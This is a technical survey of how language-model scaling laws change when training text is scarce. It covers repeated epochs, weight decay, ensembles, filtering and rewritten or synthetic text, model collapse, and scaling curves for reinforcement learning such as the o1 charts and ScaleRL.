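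Kim, Kotha and colleagues (*Pre-training under infinite compute*, 2025) asked how good a model could get from a fixed amount of text with unlimited compute. They trained models with 150 million to 1.4 billion parameters on 200 million tokens of web text. With weight decay at 0.1, too many epochs or too many parameters made the models worse. The best loss was about 3.75, and the 1.4-billion-parameter model did worse than the 600-million-parameter one.

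They then tuned weight decay together with the learning rate and the number of epochs. The best weight decay was 0.8 for the smallest model and 3.2 for the two largest, about 30 times the usual value. Now every increase in size helped, and the losses followed

L = 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02

with N in billions. The rise in loss with model size had disappeared, as Muennighoff and colleagues had expected it would with better protection against overfitting. The largest model had 140 times as many parameters as the Chinchilla rule gives for that much text. Training it for eight epochs took about 1,100 times as much compute as the Chinchilla-sized model would need for one.

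Lovelace and colleagues found that raising weight decay from 0.1 to 1.0 cut their overfitting constant, P, by about 70 percent, and raising it to 3.0 cut P by a factor of 29. With the constants for a weight decay of 1.0, the best number of epochs in the earlier example rises from about 8 to 16. But strong weight decay also makes a single pass less effective, because it constrains the model even when there is nothing to memorise. The fitted floor rose from 1.84 to 2.05 at a weight decay of 1.0 and to 2.79 at 3.0.

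Strong weight decay is therefore worthwhile only when compute is plentiful relative to text. Under their law, a weight decay of 1.0 overtakes 0.1 at about 3 × 10^18 FLOP for 250 million unique tokens. When they trained the best plan for each setting at three times that budget, perplexity was 20.3 with 1.0 and 23.1 with 0.1. With 0.1, doubling compute from 5 × 10^18 to 10^19 FLOP brought no improvement, even under the best plan.

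### Ensembles and the fivefold saving

Kim and colleagues got better results by training several models on the same text than by training one larger model. The models in this ensemble start from different random values and go through the text in different orders. To predict the next token, the researchers average the models' scores for each possible token. Kim and colleagues cite a theory that a single model tends to learn some of the useful patterns in its data and miss others, while separately trained models learn different ones.

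An ensemble of three models with 300 million parameters each reached a loss below 3.43, the estimated limit for a single model of any size. The ensemble's members worked best with twice as many epochs and usually half as much weight decay as a model trained for use alone. Each member then overfits more, but this doesn't make their averaged predictions worse.

The paper's main claim is that ensembles of large, well-regularised models need 5.17 times less text than the standard recipe to reach the same loss. This figure rests on a chain of extrapolations:

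- For each model size, the researchers fitted a curve to ensembles of up to five members and estimated the loss with infinitely many.
- They fitted a second curve to those four estimates and extended it to infinitely large members, which gave a loss of 3.17.
- A third curve, fitted to the standard recipe at four amounts of text between 200 million and 1.6 billion tokens, showed how much text that recipe would need to reach 3.17.

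Each model-size curve fits three constants to only four points, one more than in the three-run example at the start. If the estimate of 3.17 is off by 0.05, the saving could be anywhere from about 4.3 to 6.1. Repeating the single-model fit from other random starts moved its limit by at most 0.02, but Kim and colleagues did not test the longer chain this way. They advise treating the limits as rough estimates.

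Without any extrapolation to infinite size, the saving was still 3.75-fold for an ensemble of five 1.4-billion-parameter models, and 2.09-fold for a single such model with strong weight decay. Most of the claimed benefit was therefore measured in models the researchers trained. They expect it to last at larger scale because the data curves of the different recipes had similar exponents and floors, but this is less certain, since those curves cover only an eightfold range of text.

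An ensemble also takes more compute to run, since every member processes each prompt. Kim and colleagues largely avoided this by distillation, which trains one small model on a mix of the original text and text that the ensemble generates. A 300-million-parameter model trained this way kept 83 percent of the improvement from an ensemble of eight.

In a more practical test, they continued training Llama 3.2, Meta's 3-billion-parameter model, on mathematical text. An ensemble of eight models trained on 4 billion tokens averaged 40.6 percent on three mathematics tests, against 39.2 percent for one model trained on 73 billion. They describe this as a 17.5-fold reduction in data. However, the comparison overstates the benefit of ensembles, because the models trained on less text also used smaller batches, which had raised scores by about four points before any repetition or averaging. Stronger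 weight decay did not help in this test.

### Scarce text costs large models more

Strong weight decay lets researchers compare models of different sizes at their best, without overfitting obscuring the differences. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* for five model sizes, from 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and four amounts of unique text, from 100 million to 400 million tokens. They tuned the weight decay, learning rate and number of epochs for every combination.

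In the experiments, a shortage of text raised the loss of large models more than that of small ones, whereas the three-term formula predicts the same increase at every size. On the curve that Xu and colleagues fitted, having 100 million unique tokens instead of 400 million adds about 0.26 to the loss of the smallest model and 0.44 to that of the largest. The increase is greater for a large model because it has spare capacity to learn from more text, while a small model can't make full use of even the shorter text.

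No choice of constants in the three-term formula can reproduce this pattern. The formula that Xu and colleagues propose, SoftQ, combines the size and data terms before raising them to a power:

L = E + (A/N^ρ + B/U^(ρ/(1+α)))^(α/ρ)

When the model is small, the first term inside the brackets dominates and extra text makes little difference. SoftQ has five constants, the same number as the three-term formula. When fitted to the three smaller amounts of text, it predicted the losses at 400 million tokens with a typical error of 0.006, compared with 0.031 for the three-term formula and 0.033 for a version of Muennighoff's law. It also fitted Kim's runs best.

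The formula's estimate of the loss floor, E, varies widely between fits. It was practically zero when Xu and colleagues fitted three amounts of text, 0.31 when they fitted all four, and 2.44 on Kim's runs, which used the same source of web text. The formula captures how model size and the amount of text interact within the grid, but it doesn't reliably estimate the lowest loss possible on that text.

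### Diffusion models on scarce text

Xu and colleagues cite two 2025 papers that suggest a different remedy for scarce text. The papers, by Ni and colleagues and by Prabhudesai and colleagues, reported that diffusion language models beat standard ones when both train repeatedly on limited data. A diffusion language model learns to fill in tokens that the training program has hidden at random throughout a passage, whereas a standard model learns to predict the next token. Because the hidden tokens change in every epoch, the diffusion model gets a new task even when the text is the same.

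Both papers used a weight decay of 0.1. Xu and colleagues repeated the comparison on 100 million unique tokens, then trained both kinds of model with the stronger weight decay that suited the standard models. The table shows the held-out loss.

| Model and weight decay | 140 million parameters | 257 million | 664 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, 0.1 | 3.95 | 3.88 | 3.82 |
| Diffusion, 0.1 | 3.65 | 3.60 | 3.68 |
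| Standard, strong | 3.47 | 3.42 | 3.37 |
| Diffusion, strong | 3.58 | 3.48 | 3.39 |

At a weight decay of 0.1, the diffusion models' loss is 0.14 to 0.30 lower than the standard models'. With strong weight decay, both kinds improve and the standard models are slightly ahead. They may not actually be better, because a diffusion model's true loss may be lower than the upper limit that researchers can calculate. Xu and colleagues conclude that too little regularisation of the standard models explains most of the advantage reported for diffusion models in 2025.

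The researchers also tuned the learning rate of the strongly regularised standard models, so weight decay may not account for all of their improvement. For the diffusion models, they changed only the weight decay. Diffusion also used far more compute. The diffusion models with a weight decay of 0.1 trained for 500 to 800 epochs, whereas the best standard models needed 16 or 32.

Hiding tokens seems to help in its own right. Xu and colleagues trained standard next-token prediction models on each passage twice, once intact and once with some tokens hidden. When added to strong weight decay, this lowered the loss of the 1.4-billion-parameter model from 3.347 to 3.317. They estimate that the method helps as much as having about 1.3 times as much unique text at 200 to 400 million tokens, but only 1.06 times as much at 100 million.

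### From millions of tokens to trillions

These experiments are much smaller than the training runs they are meant to inform. Muennighoff's largest run took about 9 × 10^21 FLOP, roughly 1/50,000 of the estimate for Grok 4. Its four-epoch version used 44 billion unique tokens, about 1/800 of the 36-trillion-token set described earlier. The later studies are smaller still. Lovelace's largest run took 3 × 10^19 FLOP, and neither Kim's nor Xu's group repeated more than 1.6 billion tokens of general web text.

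At frontier scale, the fitted penalties give different answers about whether repeating the text even once helps. For a model with 500 billion parameters and 10 trillion unique tokens, trained at ordinary weight decay, a second epoch would lower the data penalty by about 0.0035 under Lovelace's constants. The added overfitting would be 0.0012 under the one-constant formula, so the second epoch would help, but 0.014 under the four-constant formula, so it would do harm. Lovelace and colleagues acknowledge that they can't confirm their exponents at such scales.

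Muennighoff's result for 8.7 billion parameters is the closest evidence, and it supports modest repetition. Nesov's projection for 2028 requires only about two epochs, well within the range where repeated text was nearly as good as fresh text. Developers could reach the more extreme conditions in the other studies soon afterwards. If a developer's text stopped growing while its compute kept rising fivefold a year, the developer could go from one epoch at 20 tokens per parameter to four epochs at one token per parameter in less than three years.

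## Filtered, rewritten and synthetic text

A developer who is short of text can alter it before training. Software can remove copies and junk, and a language model can rewrite the remaining pages or write new ones, producing what researchers call synthetic text. These steps change the data behind the scaling curve, so a curve fitted to one dataset may be a poor guide to another, even if both started as the same web pages.

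### Curves that shift and curves that tilt

Text enters the three-term formula through the data penalty, B/D^β. Suppose cleaning makes each token worth k of the old ones. The penalty becomes

B/(kD)^β = (B · k^−β)/D^β

B falls but the exponent β does not change, so the saving is the same at every scale. If cleaning also changes β, the saving depends on scale, as it seems to when transformers replace LSTMs.

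In *How Text Quality Interventions Reshape Neural Scaling Laws for LLMs*, Ardalani, Kang and colleagues (2026) built 23 datasets from one archive of web pages, 14 with filters and nine with text that a language model had rewritten. They trained over 2,000 models, with 100 million to 8 billion parameters, and fitted the scaling formula to each dataset separately. All five constants in the formula changed, which also changed the best way to split compute between model size and training data. On the starting collection, the best model size grew with compute C as C^0.48, close to Chinchilla's result. After the researchers removed offensive pages, it grew as C^0.30, so with ten times the compute, the best model was twice as large rather than three times as large.

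When the curves for different datasets were extended to the compute budget of Llama 3.1, Meta's model with 405 billion parameters, their estimates differed by up to 14-fold for the best model size and up to 182-fold for the best number of tokens per parameter.

That extrapolates compute about 20,000-fold, and the exponents behind it are unreliable. Every model had the same peak learning rate and a batch of about a million tokens, so the shortest runs, at 100 million tokens, made only about 100 parameter updates. Settings like these distorted Kaplan's exponent. The fitted floors are also hard to believe. In principle, the floor cannot fall below the unpredictability of the test text, which doesn't depend on how the training text is cleaned. Yet the fitted values ranged from 0.05 to 1.35 across the filtered datasets, and a floor of 0.05 would mean a perfect model typically gives the true next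 token a probability of about 95 percent. Because errors in the floor and the exponents partly cancel, some of the tilt probably comes from the fitting. All the datasets share these weaknesses, though, so comparisons between them are more reliable than any single exponent.

### Copies, links and lost pages

Removing duplicates helped most. Ardalani and colleagues estimate that deleting exact copies, which left 83 percent of the text, cut the compute needed to reach a given loss 100-fold. A looser rule, which also removed pages that were about 70 percent alike, cut it another tenfold. They put the total reduction at 300-fold, although the two steps multiply to 1,000-fold, presumably because the ratios come from different points on the curves. With their published constants, deleting exact copies cuts compute by a factor of roughly 10 near their largest runs, a few dozen at Llama 3.1's budget,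 and 100 only at larger budgets.

This is surprising, given the evidence that four epochs do little harm. One possible reason is that an extra epoch repeats everything equally, whereas copies on the web may come mostly from a few pages, such as legal notices, that recur many times. The software also kept the most predictable page from each group of near-copies, so it selected for quality as well as removing repeats.

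Filtering by PageRank, a score based on how many other pages link to a page, worked less well. Highly ranked pages made better training text than low-ranked ones, but keeping only the top group was no better than keeping everything. Unranked pages did better, perhaps because they were newer.

However, the whole sequence of filters left only about 1 percent of the original collection. A developer with plenty of web pages can accept that loss in exchange for better text, but one who is running out would soon have to train on the remaining text more than once. The best filter also depends on the test text. The researchers ranked the filters by each fitted constant, and the rankings agreed only moderately from one test text to another.

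### Rewritten web pages

Rewriting keeps pages that a filter would discard. *Rephrasing the Web* (Maini, Seto and colleagues, 2024) used a 7-billion-parameter model to rewrite web passages in several styles, such as Wikipedia prose or questions and answers, and then trained new models on equal parts original and rewritten text. These models needed about a third of the compute to match models trained only on the original text. At equal compute, their perplexity on a varied collection of other text was more than 10 percent lower.

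The mixture did slightly worse on held-out pages from the original web collection. Maini and colleagues point out that a model trained on two kinds of text is no longer fitting the web pages alone, and they attribute part of the gain in test scores to text whose style resembles the tests. The scores fit this explanation. The average over eight general tests rose from 47.4 to 49.4 percent, and about 40 percent of that gain came from one test, TruthfulQA. A better scaling curve can therefore mean that the training text is closer to the test.

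*Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025) made a larger comparison, using over 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters and up to 200 billion training tokens. At the larger data budgets, models trained on one third rewritten text and two thirds ordinary web text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on web text alone. Training only on rewritten text was no faster than training on web text. Training only on textbooks that a model had written from outlines gave notably worse results, but a mix with one third textbooks beat plain web text after about 20 billion tokens.

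The best share of rewritten text settled at about 30 percent as models and datasets grew. That figure is approximate, because the detailed search covered 20 and 50 percent but nothing in between. Text rewritten by an 8-billion-parameter model was better than text rewritten by a 3-billion-parameter one, but using a 70-billion-parameter model brought no further improvement and sometimes gave worse results.

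The saving appears to grow with the amount of text. For web text mixed with one third questions and answers, Ardalani and colleagues fitted a β of 0.341, compared with 0.321 for web text alone. With their constants, matching the data penalty of a billion tokens of the mixture takes 2.4 times as many tokens of plain web text, and matching that of 100 billion takes 3.2 times as many. The mixture also had a smaller size penalty in this range, so the total saving is larger than these ratios.

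It is less clear whether rewriting lowers the floor. Kang and colleagues projected a lower floor for every mixture than for web text alone, and took this as evidence that synthetic text need not do harm. But in later fits by Ardalani's group, a mixture with two-thirds questions and answers had a floor of 1.53, above the 1.42 for web text. The two papers share most of their authors and their rewriting recipes, so the disagreement more likely comes from the fits and the test text than from the data.

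The speed-up is less impressive for two other reasons: Kang's web text was unfiltered, which left a rewriter plenty to improve, and the speed-up doesn't count the compute used for rewriting. At two operations per parameter, a 7-billion-parameter model needs about 14 billion operations to write a token and about as many to read the source text. Training a 1-billion-parameter model on a token takes only 6 billion. If a third of the tokens are rewritten, a 5- to 10-fold saving falls to about 2- to 4-fold. For a model with 100 billion parameters, rewriting adds less than 2 percent to the training compute, and several models can train on the same rewritten text.

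### How much a derived token is worth

These experiments had as much web text as they needed. Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, asked what rewriting adds when the original text is fixed. They call any token made from the original text a derived token, whether by repetition or paraphrase, and count it as a fraction η of a fresh one:

L = E + A/N^α + B/(D + η · D′)^β

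D is the fresh text and D′ the derived text. Let r = D′/D, the amount of derived text per fresh token. The fraction then follows

η = (R\*/r) · (1 − e^(−r/R\*))

When r is small, η is close to 1 and a derived token is almost as good as a fresh one. As r grows, η shrinks and the total gain, η · r, approaches R\*, so the paraphrases can never be worth more than R\* times the original text, however many the developer adds. This makes sense because every paraphrase comes from the same passages. Once a model has learned their content, another version adds little except new wording.

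Muennighoff's effective-data formula has the same shape, with R\* fixed at about 15. Qin and colleagues let it vary:

R\* = K · (D/N)^ρ · N^σ

Both fitted exponents are negative, so the ceiling falls as models grow and as fresh text becomes more plentiful. Larger models may get more out of the first pass. At a fixed number of tokens per parameter, a tenfold increase in model size divides the ceiling by about 2.6 for repetition but by about 20 for paraphrasing. The table shows the ceilings that the fitted constants give at 20 tokens per parameter.

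| Parameters | R\* for repetition | R\* for paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|
| 50 million | 11 | 18 |
| 100 million | 8 | 7 |
| 600 million | 4 | 0.7 |
| 3 billion (extrapolated) | 2 | 0.09 |
| 7 billion (extrapolated) | 1.5 | 0.03 |

For a 50-million-parameter model with 1 billion fresh tokens, adding sixteen paraphrases of the whole dataset helps as much as adding about 10.6 billion fresh tokens. For a 600-million-parameter model with 12 billion fresh tokens, sixteen paraphrases amount to 192 billion tokens but help less than 9 billion more fresh tokens would.

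At this ratio, paraphrasing is clearly better for models below about 50 million parameters, and repetition is clearly better above about 190 million. Paraphrasing does better when there is less fresh text. The paper recommends it for models up to 600 million parameters with fewer than 20 tokens per parameter, but this is too broad for the largest of these models. At 600 million parameters, the error ranges of the two methods overlap when text is scarce, and repetition is better beyond about 8 tokens per parameter.

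Qin and colleagues also say that paraphrasing is ineffective for models with 7 billion parameters or more, and they recommend four epochs for models with about 3 billion. They trained no model with more than 600 million parameters, so this advice extrapolates the power law for R\* by a factor of at least 12 in model size. To test such extrapolation, they fitted the law to models with 14 and 30 million parameters and predicted the losses of models with up to 600 million. The typical error was about 8 percent, which is large compared with the differences in loss between the options a developer would be considering.

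Muennighoff's 8.7-billion-parameter model provides a rough independent check on the law. Training it for four epochs raised its loss by only 0.5 percent, whereas Qin's constants predict a rise of about 2 percent. The two groups used different text and training settings, but the comparison suggests that the law may underestimate the value of derived text in large models.

The paraphrasing result may also depend on the rewriting model, which had only 1.7 billion parameters. It doesn't contradict Kang's speed-up. Kang's group replaced some raw web pages with cleaner text and tested on other sources, so a rewritten token could be worth more than a raw one. Qin's group started with a curated collection and tested on held-out documents from it, and their formula doesn't allow a derived token to be worth more than a fresh one.

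### Training on model output

If training on rewritten text helps once, developers might be tempted to repeat the rewriting with each new model. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) warned in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* that this can degrade models, a process they call model collapse. Rare content disappears first. Suppose a fact appears in one passage per million, and a model that has learned this frequency perfectly generates a million passages. The chance that none contains the fact is about 37 percent. If none does, a successor trained only on those passages cannot learn the fact, and neither can any later model trained the same way.

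In one test, researchers fine-tuned (further trained) a language model with 125 million parameters on Wikipedia text, then trained each new generation on the output of the last. Later models produced more of the text that the first model was likely to produce, along with some that it would never have produced. When each generation's training data also included 10 percent of the original text, performance fell only slightly.

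Collapse of this kind would also bend a scaling curve. Much of what a model learns from extra text is rare material, so a dataset without it could seem adequate in a small run but stop improving the model in a large one.

The main reply is that the worst results come from discarding the human text. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, trained successive language models on short stories. The loss rose with every generation when each model's output replaced the previous data, but it stayed level or fell when they added the output to all the earlier data. Generating larger datasets without the original stories only slowed the rise in loss.

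They explained the difference with a simple linear model. If each generation replaces the data, it adds the same amount of error, so the total grows in proportion to the number of generations. If the data accumulate, the new output is an ever smaller share of the whole, and generation i adds only 1/i² as much. The sum

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …

never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, so the error has a limit. The experiments were less uniform than the theory. Image models still lost some detail and variety when data accumulated, and the "original" stories for the language models were themselves the work of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

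Some of the dispute is about what "model collapse" means. In *Position*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) counted eight definitions in 28 papers, ranging from any rise in loss to a loss that grows without limit. In one version of Shumailov's experiment, perplexity levelled off 12.5 to 50 percent above that of the first model, which is collapse under the first of those definitions but not the second. Schaeffer and colleagues consider the catastrophic scenarios unrealistic because developers don't delete their old data, but they take the loss of rare content seriously.

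Developers often can't tell which web pages a model wrote. Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, studied this case using a bell-shaped distribution instead of language. Each round adds a mixture of real and generated samples, and the distribution is estimated from all of them without distinguishing between the two. The estimate still converges on the true distribution if a fixed share of each batch is real, however small. If up to half of each batch is generated, the estimate of the average improves as fast as with real data alone, apart from a constant factor. Above half, it improves much more slowly. At 90 percent generated, halving the squared error takes about 32 times as many rounds in total. Jassem's estimate that one in three new web pages shows signs of AI generation is below the halfway point, but nobody knows whether language models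 have the same threshold.

Kang's results are the closest to real practice, but they cover only one round of generation. Rewritten text did no visible harm, but the generated textbooks showed some of the damage predicted by theories of collapse. This fits the explanation above, because a model rewriting a human page can preserve its rare details, while a model writing from an outline has to supply such details itself.

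### Data closer to the task

Changes in training text may explain much of the apparent progress in AI. Web pages contain far more gossip, advertising and forum chat than advanced mathematics, and a model tends to learn common patterns before rare ones. A model trained on ordinary web text might need to be enormous, and to train for a very long time, to become good at mathematics. If the developer fills the dataset with mathematics and code, a much smaller model can reach the same level. Its scores then jump without any improvement in the learning method. Developers shift training further towards such skills by generating tasks for reinforcement learning.

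This argument fits the uneven gains among models with 13 billion parameters, which improved far more on competition mathematics than on the knowledge-heavy MMLU-Pro. It also fits Maini's mixture, which improved performance on question-answering tests but slightly worsened it on ordinary web pages. Neither result is conclusive, because better training methods could also favour mathematics, and a small model can store only a limited number of facts regardless of its data.

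A developer could test the effects of data and methods directly by training models with an old method and a new one, each on an old dataset and a new one, at several compute budgets. If data account for most of the progress, the old method should recover most of the gain when used with the new dataset. The results would also show whether the new data shift the scaling curve or change its slope, and whether some methods help only with better text.

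The choice of tests matters just as much. If developers have mainly moved their data closer to familiar benchmarks, the gains should shrink on tasks written after the datasets were complete, especially in fields that developers had no reason to target. A method that helps models learn more from every token should also raise those scores and lower the loss on ordinary web text that neither dataset favours.

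## The o1 chart and ScaleRL: curves for reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning eases the shortage of text, because the model writes most of its own training material. The developer has to supply problems and a reliable way to grade the answers. Researchers have drawn scaling curves for it too, with a test score in place of the loss. As with pre-training curves, it is hard to tell from the early points where these curves will level off.

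### Learning from graded attempts

In the usual method, the model writes several attempts at the same problem and a grader scores each one. The training program makes the tokens of above-average attempts more probable and those of below-average attempts less probable. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, had a model write 16 attempts at each mathematics problem and scored each attempt +1 if its final answer was right and −1 if it was wrong. If 4 of the 16 are right, the average is −0.5, so each right attempt is 1.5 above the average and each wrong one is 0.5 below it. If all 16 are right, or all wrong, no attempt differs from the average and the model learns nothing from that problem.

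Useful problems are therefore ones the model solves only some of the time, so a developer needs harder problems as the model improves. The grader also has to be inexpensive to run and hard to fool. Software can check whether two mathematical expressions are equal or whether a program passes its tests, but it can't check a business plan that way.

### Two charts without numbers

In September 2024, OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* introduced o1, a model trained by reinforcement learning to write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. Two charts in the announcement showed o1's accuracy on AIME, a mathematics exam for the strongest American high-school students. One plotted accuracy against the compute used for reinforcement learning, and the other against the compute used to answer the questions. In each chart, a few dots lay close to a straight line. The compute axes were logarithmic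 and had no numbers, so readers could see that accuracy rose steadily but not how much compute any dot represented.

OpenAI's o1 solved 74 percent of the 2024 AIME problems with one attempt at each, while the earlier GPT-4o solved 12 percent. OpenAI said that the constraints on scaling this approach "differ substantially from those of LLM pretraining", but didn't list them.

### Ord's reading of the slopes

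In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Toby Ord measured the o1 charts and worked out that both compute axes covered a hundredfold range. A later version of the chart with relative numbers confirmed this. Over that range, longer thinking raised accuracy from about 20 to 80 percent, while more training raised it only from about 33 to 66 percent, a slope roughly half as steep. On a logarithmic axis, half the slope means twice as many tenfold increases in compute for the same gain, so Ord estimated that going from 20 to 80 percent takes 100 times more thinking or 10,000 times more training.

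The first chart alone gives a factor closer to 4,000. But OpenAI later published a training chart covering o1 and its successor, o3, in which accuracy rose from about 26 to 88 percent as compute increased 10,000-fold. That is 15.5 points per tenfold increase, close to the 16.5 points in the first chart. After about ten times as much reinforcement learning as o1, o3 also needed about a third as many tokens to reach the same score, which fits the same exchange rate.

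Ord then considered how scaling up reinforcement learning affects total training compute. If reinforcement learning uses 1 percent as much compute as pre-training, increasing it tenfold raises the total only from 1.01 to 1.10 times the pre-training amount. Once the two are equal, as a chart from xAI suggested they were for Grok 4, the next tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5, and later ones multiply it by nearly ten. Early gains took little additional compute because reinforcement learning started from almost none.

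To compare this with a new generation of GPT models, Ord used two estimates that a hundredfold increase in pre-training is worth about a thousandfold increase in thinking. The curve for reinforcement learning has half the slope of the curve for thinking, so the same gain would take a millionfold increase in reinforcement learning. Ord concluded in November 2025 that developers might manage another 10- or 100-fold increase, and that most later gains would have to come from longer thinking, which costs money every time someone uses the model.

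The millionfold figure is the weakest part of the analysis. It is the product of rough exchange rates from different settings, including one from a study of board games. A straight line through exam scores also can't continue for long, because at 15.5 points per tenfold increase in training, o3 would pass 100 percent after about six times more training. Ord thinks the line is the middle of a larger S-curve.

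Readers raised other objections under a forum version of the essay, *How well does RL scale* (2025). One argued that reinforcement learning and longer thinking aren't interchangeable, because the training raises the level at which longer thinking stops helping. Without it, a model might never reach the trained model's score, however long it thinks. Ord agreed that training makes longer thinking productive and replied that this was his point, because users then have to pay for the thinking as well. Another reader questioned Ord's explanation for the shallow slope, which was that reinforcement learning gets less than a ten-thousandth as much information per operation as pre-training, since a whole attempt earns only one score. A constant inefficiency moves a curve sideways on a logarithmic axis without changing its slope, so the inefficiency would have to grow during training to make the slope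 shallower.

These objections weaken Ord's exact numbers more than his argument about cost. That argument implies a slowdown, though not necessarily a halt. If training budgets grow fivefold a year and reinforcement learning keeps its share, a slope of 15.5 points per tenfold increase still adds about 11 points a year on a test like AIME. This also assumes that the slope stays the same when developers change their methods.

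### An S-curve with a ceiling

Khatri and colleagues, who worked mostly at Meta, had far more points to fit. They used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, mostly to compare training methods on a model with 8 billion parameters, and combined the best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL. Every 100 training steps, they tested the model on 1,000 held-out mathematics problems, with 16 attempts at each. They fitted the share of correct attempts, R, to

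R = R₀ + (A − R₀)/(1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the starting score and A is the ceiling. C is compute, here in GPU-hours, and C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain. B sets how steeply the curve rises.

| ScaleRL run | Midpoint, GPU-hours | B | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 2,542 | 1.92 | 0.610 |
| Longer answers allowed | 11,272 | 1.89 | 0.645 |
| Larger batches | 10,909 | 1.70 | 0.645 |
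| Larger model (Llama 4 Scout) | 4,242 | 1.65 | 0.710 |

Three repeats of the standard run gave ceilings within about 0.02 of one another, so the differences in the table are probably real. By these constants, the standard run has made 39 percent of its gain after 2,000 GPU-hours, and the run with larger batches only 5 percent, so a developer who stopped there would choose the standard run even though its ceiling is lower.

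For the main test, Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of the run with larger batches and extended it to 100,000. The later scores lay close to the prediction, which is good evidence that training stayed stable and that the curve was levelling off. But this is a much easier test of long-range forecasting than it sounds, because by 50,000 GPU-hours the run had already used 4.6 times the compute at the curve's midpoint and made about 93 percent of its gain. Doubling the compute brought it to 98 percent, raising the score by at most 3 percentage points. The forecast for Llama 4 Scout, from 16,000 to 45,000 GPU-hours, covered the rise from 90 to 98 percent of its gain.

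The estimated ceiling still depended on the choice of formula. A power law with a ceiling, fitted to the same points, put the ceiling at 1.0, meaning that the model would eventually solve everything. Leaving out the points before 5,000 GPU-hours lowered the power law's estimate to 0.74, while the S-curve gave 0.645 with or without them. The S-curve's estimate was stable partly because the fitting procedure searched only for ceilings between 0.45 and 0.80. But 0.645 is well inside that range, and the run did level off near it.

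### Why early points can't show the ceiling

Suppose the developer has only the beginning of the curve. Multiplying the top and bottom of the fraction by C^B gives

R − R₀ = (A − R₀) · C^B/(C^B + C_mid^B)

Well below the midpoint, C^B is tiny compared with C_mid^B, so the formula is close to

R − R₀ ≈ [(A − R₀)/C_mid^B] · C^B

This is a power law with no ceiling. The early points can determine the steepness, B, and the quantity in square brackets. They can't distinguish a high, distant ceiling from a low, near one, because A and C_mid can rise together without changing the bracketed quantity.

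For example, suppose two curves both start at 30 percent with B = 1.5. The first has a ceiling of 60 percent and a midpoint of 10,000 GPU-hours. The second has a ceiling of 90 percent, so its total gain is twice as large, and a midpoint of about 15,900 GPU-hours, which is 2^(1/1.5) times the first curve's midpoint.

| GPU-hours | Score, ceiling of 60% | Score, ceiling of 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 30.9% | 30.9% |
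| 2,000 | 32.5% | 32.6% |
| 5,000 | 37.8% | 39.0% |
| 10,000 | 45.0% | 50.0% |
| 100,000 | 59.1% | 86.4% |

With 16 attempts at each of 1,000 problems, chance alone causes a typical error of up to 0.4 points in each score. At 2,000 GPU-hours the curves are only 0.1 points apart, so no fitting method could reliably distinguish them. They become distinguishable at around 5,000 GPU-hours, but only if B is the same for both and the formula is right.

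The middle of the curve is not much better for estimating the ceiling. Near the midpoint, the score rises almost in a straight line against the logarithm of compute, as on the o1 charts, and each tenfold increase in compute adds about 0.58 · B · (A − R₀). The slope gives only the product of B and (A − R₀), so a curve with a small B and a high ceiling A can look the same as one with a larger B and a lower ceiling until one of them bends.

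### Longer runs and smaller models in 2026

Microsoft AI (2026) said it designed the reinforcement learning for its MAI-Thinking-1 model to give steady gains each time compute was multiplied by a given factor, over many thousands of steps. A long straight stretch on the curve shows that the method keeps working, but not where its ceiling is.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared the straight line and the S-curve in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model for 200 steps, fitted both formulas, and then continued training to 350 steps, nearly twice the compute. The two fits were often almost indistinguishable over the first 200 steps. After that, a run trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, while a run trained on mathematics and code bent as the S-curve predicted. Forecasts were good for mathematics but less reliable for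 coding and planning tests. If the mix of training problems can determine which formula predicts better within one doubling of compute, neither is reliable over a hundredfold increase.

*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave up on estimating the ceiling for most of its models because the runs were too short to level off. The study used chess, which allowed control over both stages of training. Models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters were pre-trained on records of human games, and selected models were then trained with reinforcement learning on puzzles with known solutions. The more tokens of human games a model had been trained on, the faster its score rose during reinforcement learning (a correlation of 0.84). A model's pre-training loss also predicted its score after a given amount of reinforcement learning. A 1-billion-parameter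 language model trained on mathematical text showed the same pattern.

This result is unwelcome for developers who are short of text. Reinforcement learning may need little new text itself, but its returns seem to depend on how much text the model was pre-trained on. In the chess experiments, the best share of compute for reinforcement learning rose with the budget, from 5 to 32 percent for a model with 20 million parameters, so pre-training isn't the better use of compute at every scale. These models are small, and nobody has shown that the relation holds for the largest ones.

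It is also unclear how much the training adds to what the model could already do. In 12.7 percent of its answers, Cheng's mathematics-trained model used an approach missing from the original model's 16 attempts at the same question. Some of those approaches may have been new to the model, but 16 attempts can easily miss an approach it rarely uses.

### Problems and graders in place of text

For ScaleRL, Khatri and colleagues used only about 53,000 problems and went through them repeatedly, dropping any that the model had learned to solve at least 90 percent of the time. Repeating a problem is less wasteful than repeating a web page, because the model writes new attempts on each pass. But the fitted ceiling of 0.645 applies to one model and one set of problems. The researchers left the effect of more or better problems to future work, so the ceiling could partly reflect a shortage of data.

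Developers are paying for more human data and training tasks. SemiAnalysis' *The Future of Meta Superintelligence* puts the annual revenue of three suppliers, Mercor, Surge and Handshake, at over a billion dollars each, and that of several companies barely a year old at around $100 million. It argues that Sutskever was wrong to compare data to fossil fuel, because enough demand will always produce more good data. The revenue shows that demand exists, but it is weaker evidence that good data is abundant, since spending also rises when each useful problem becomes harder to make.

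### Quantity, quality and coverage

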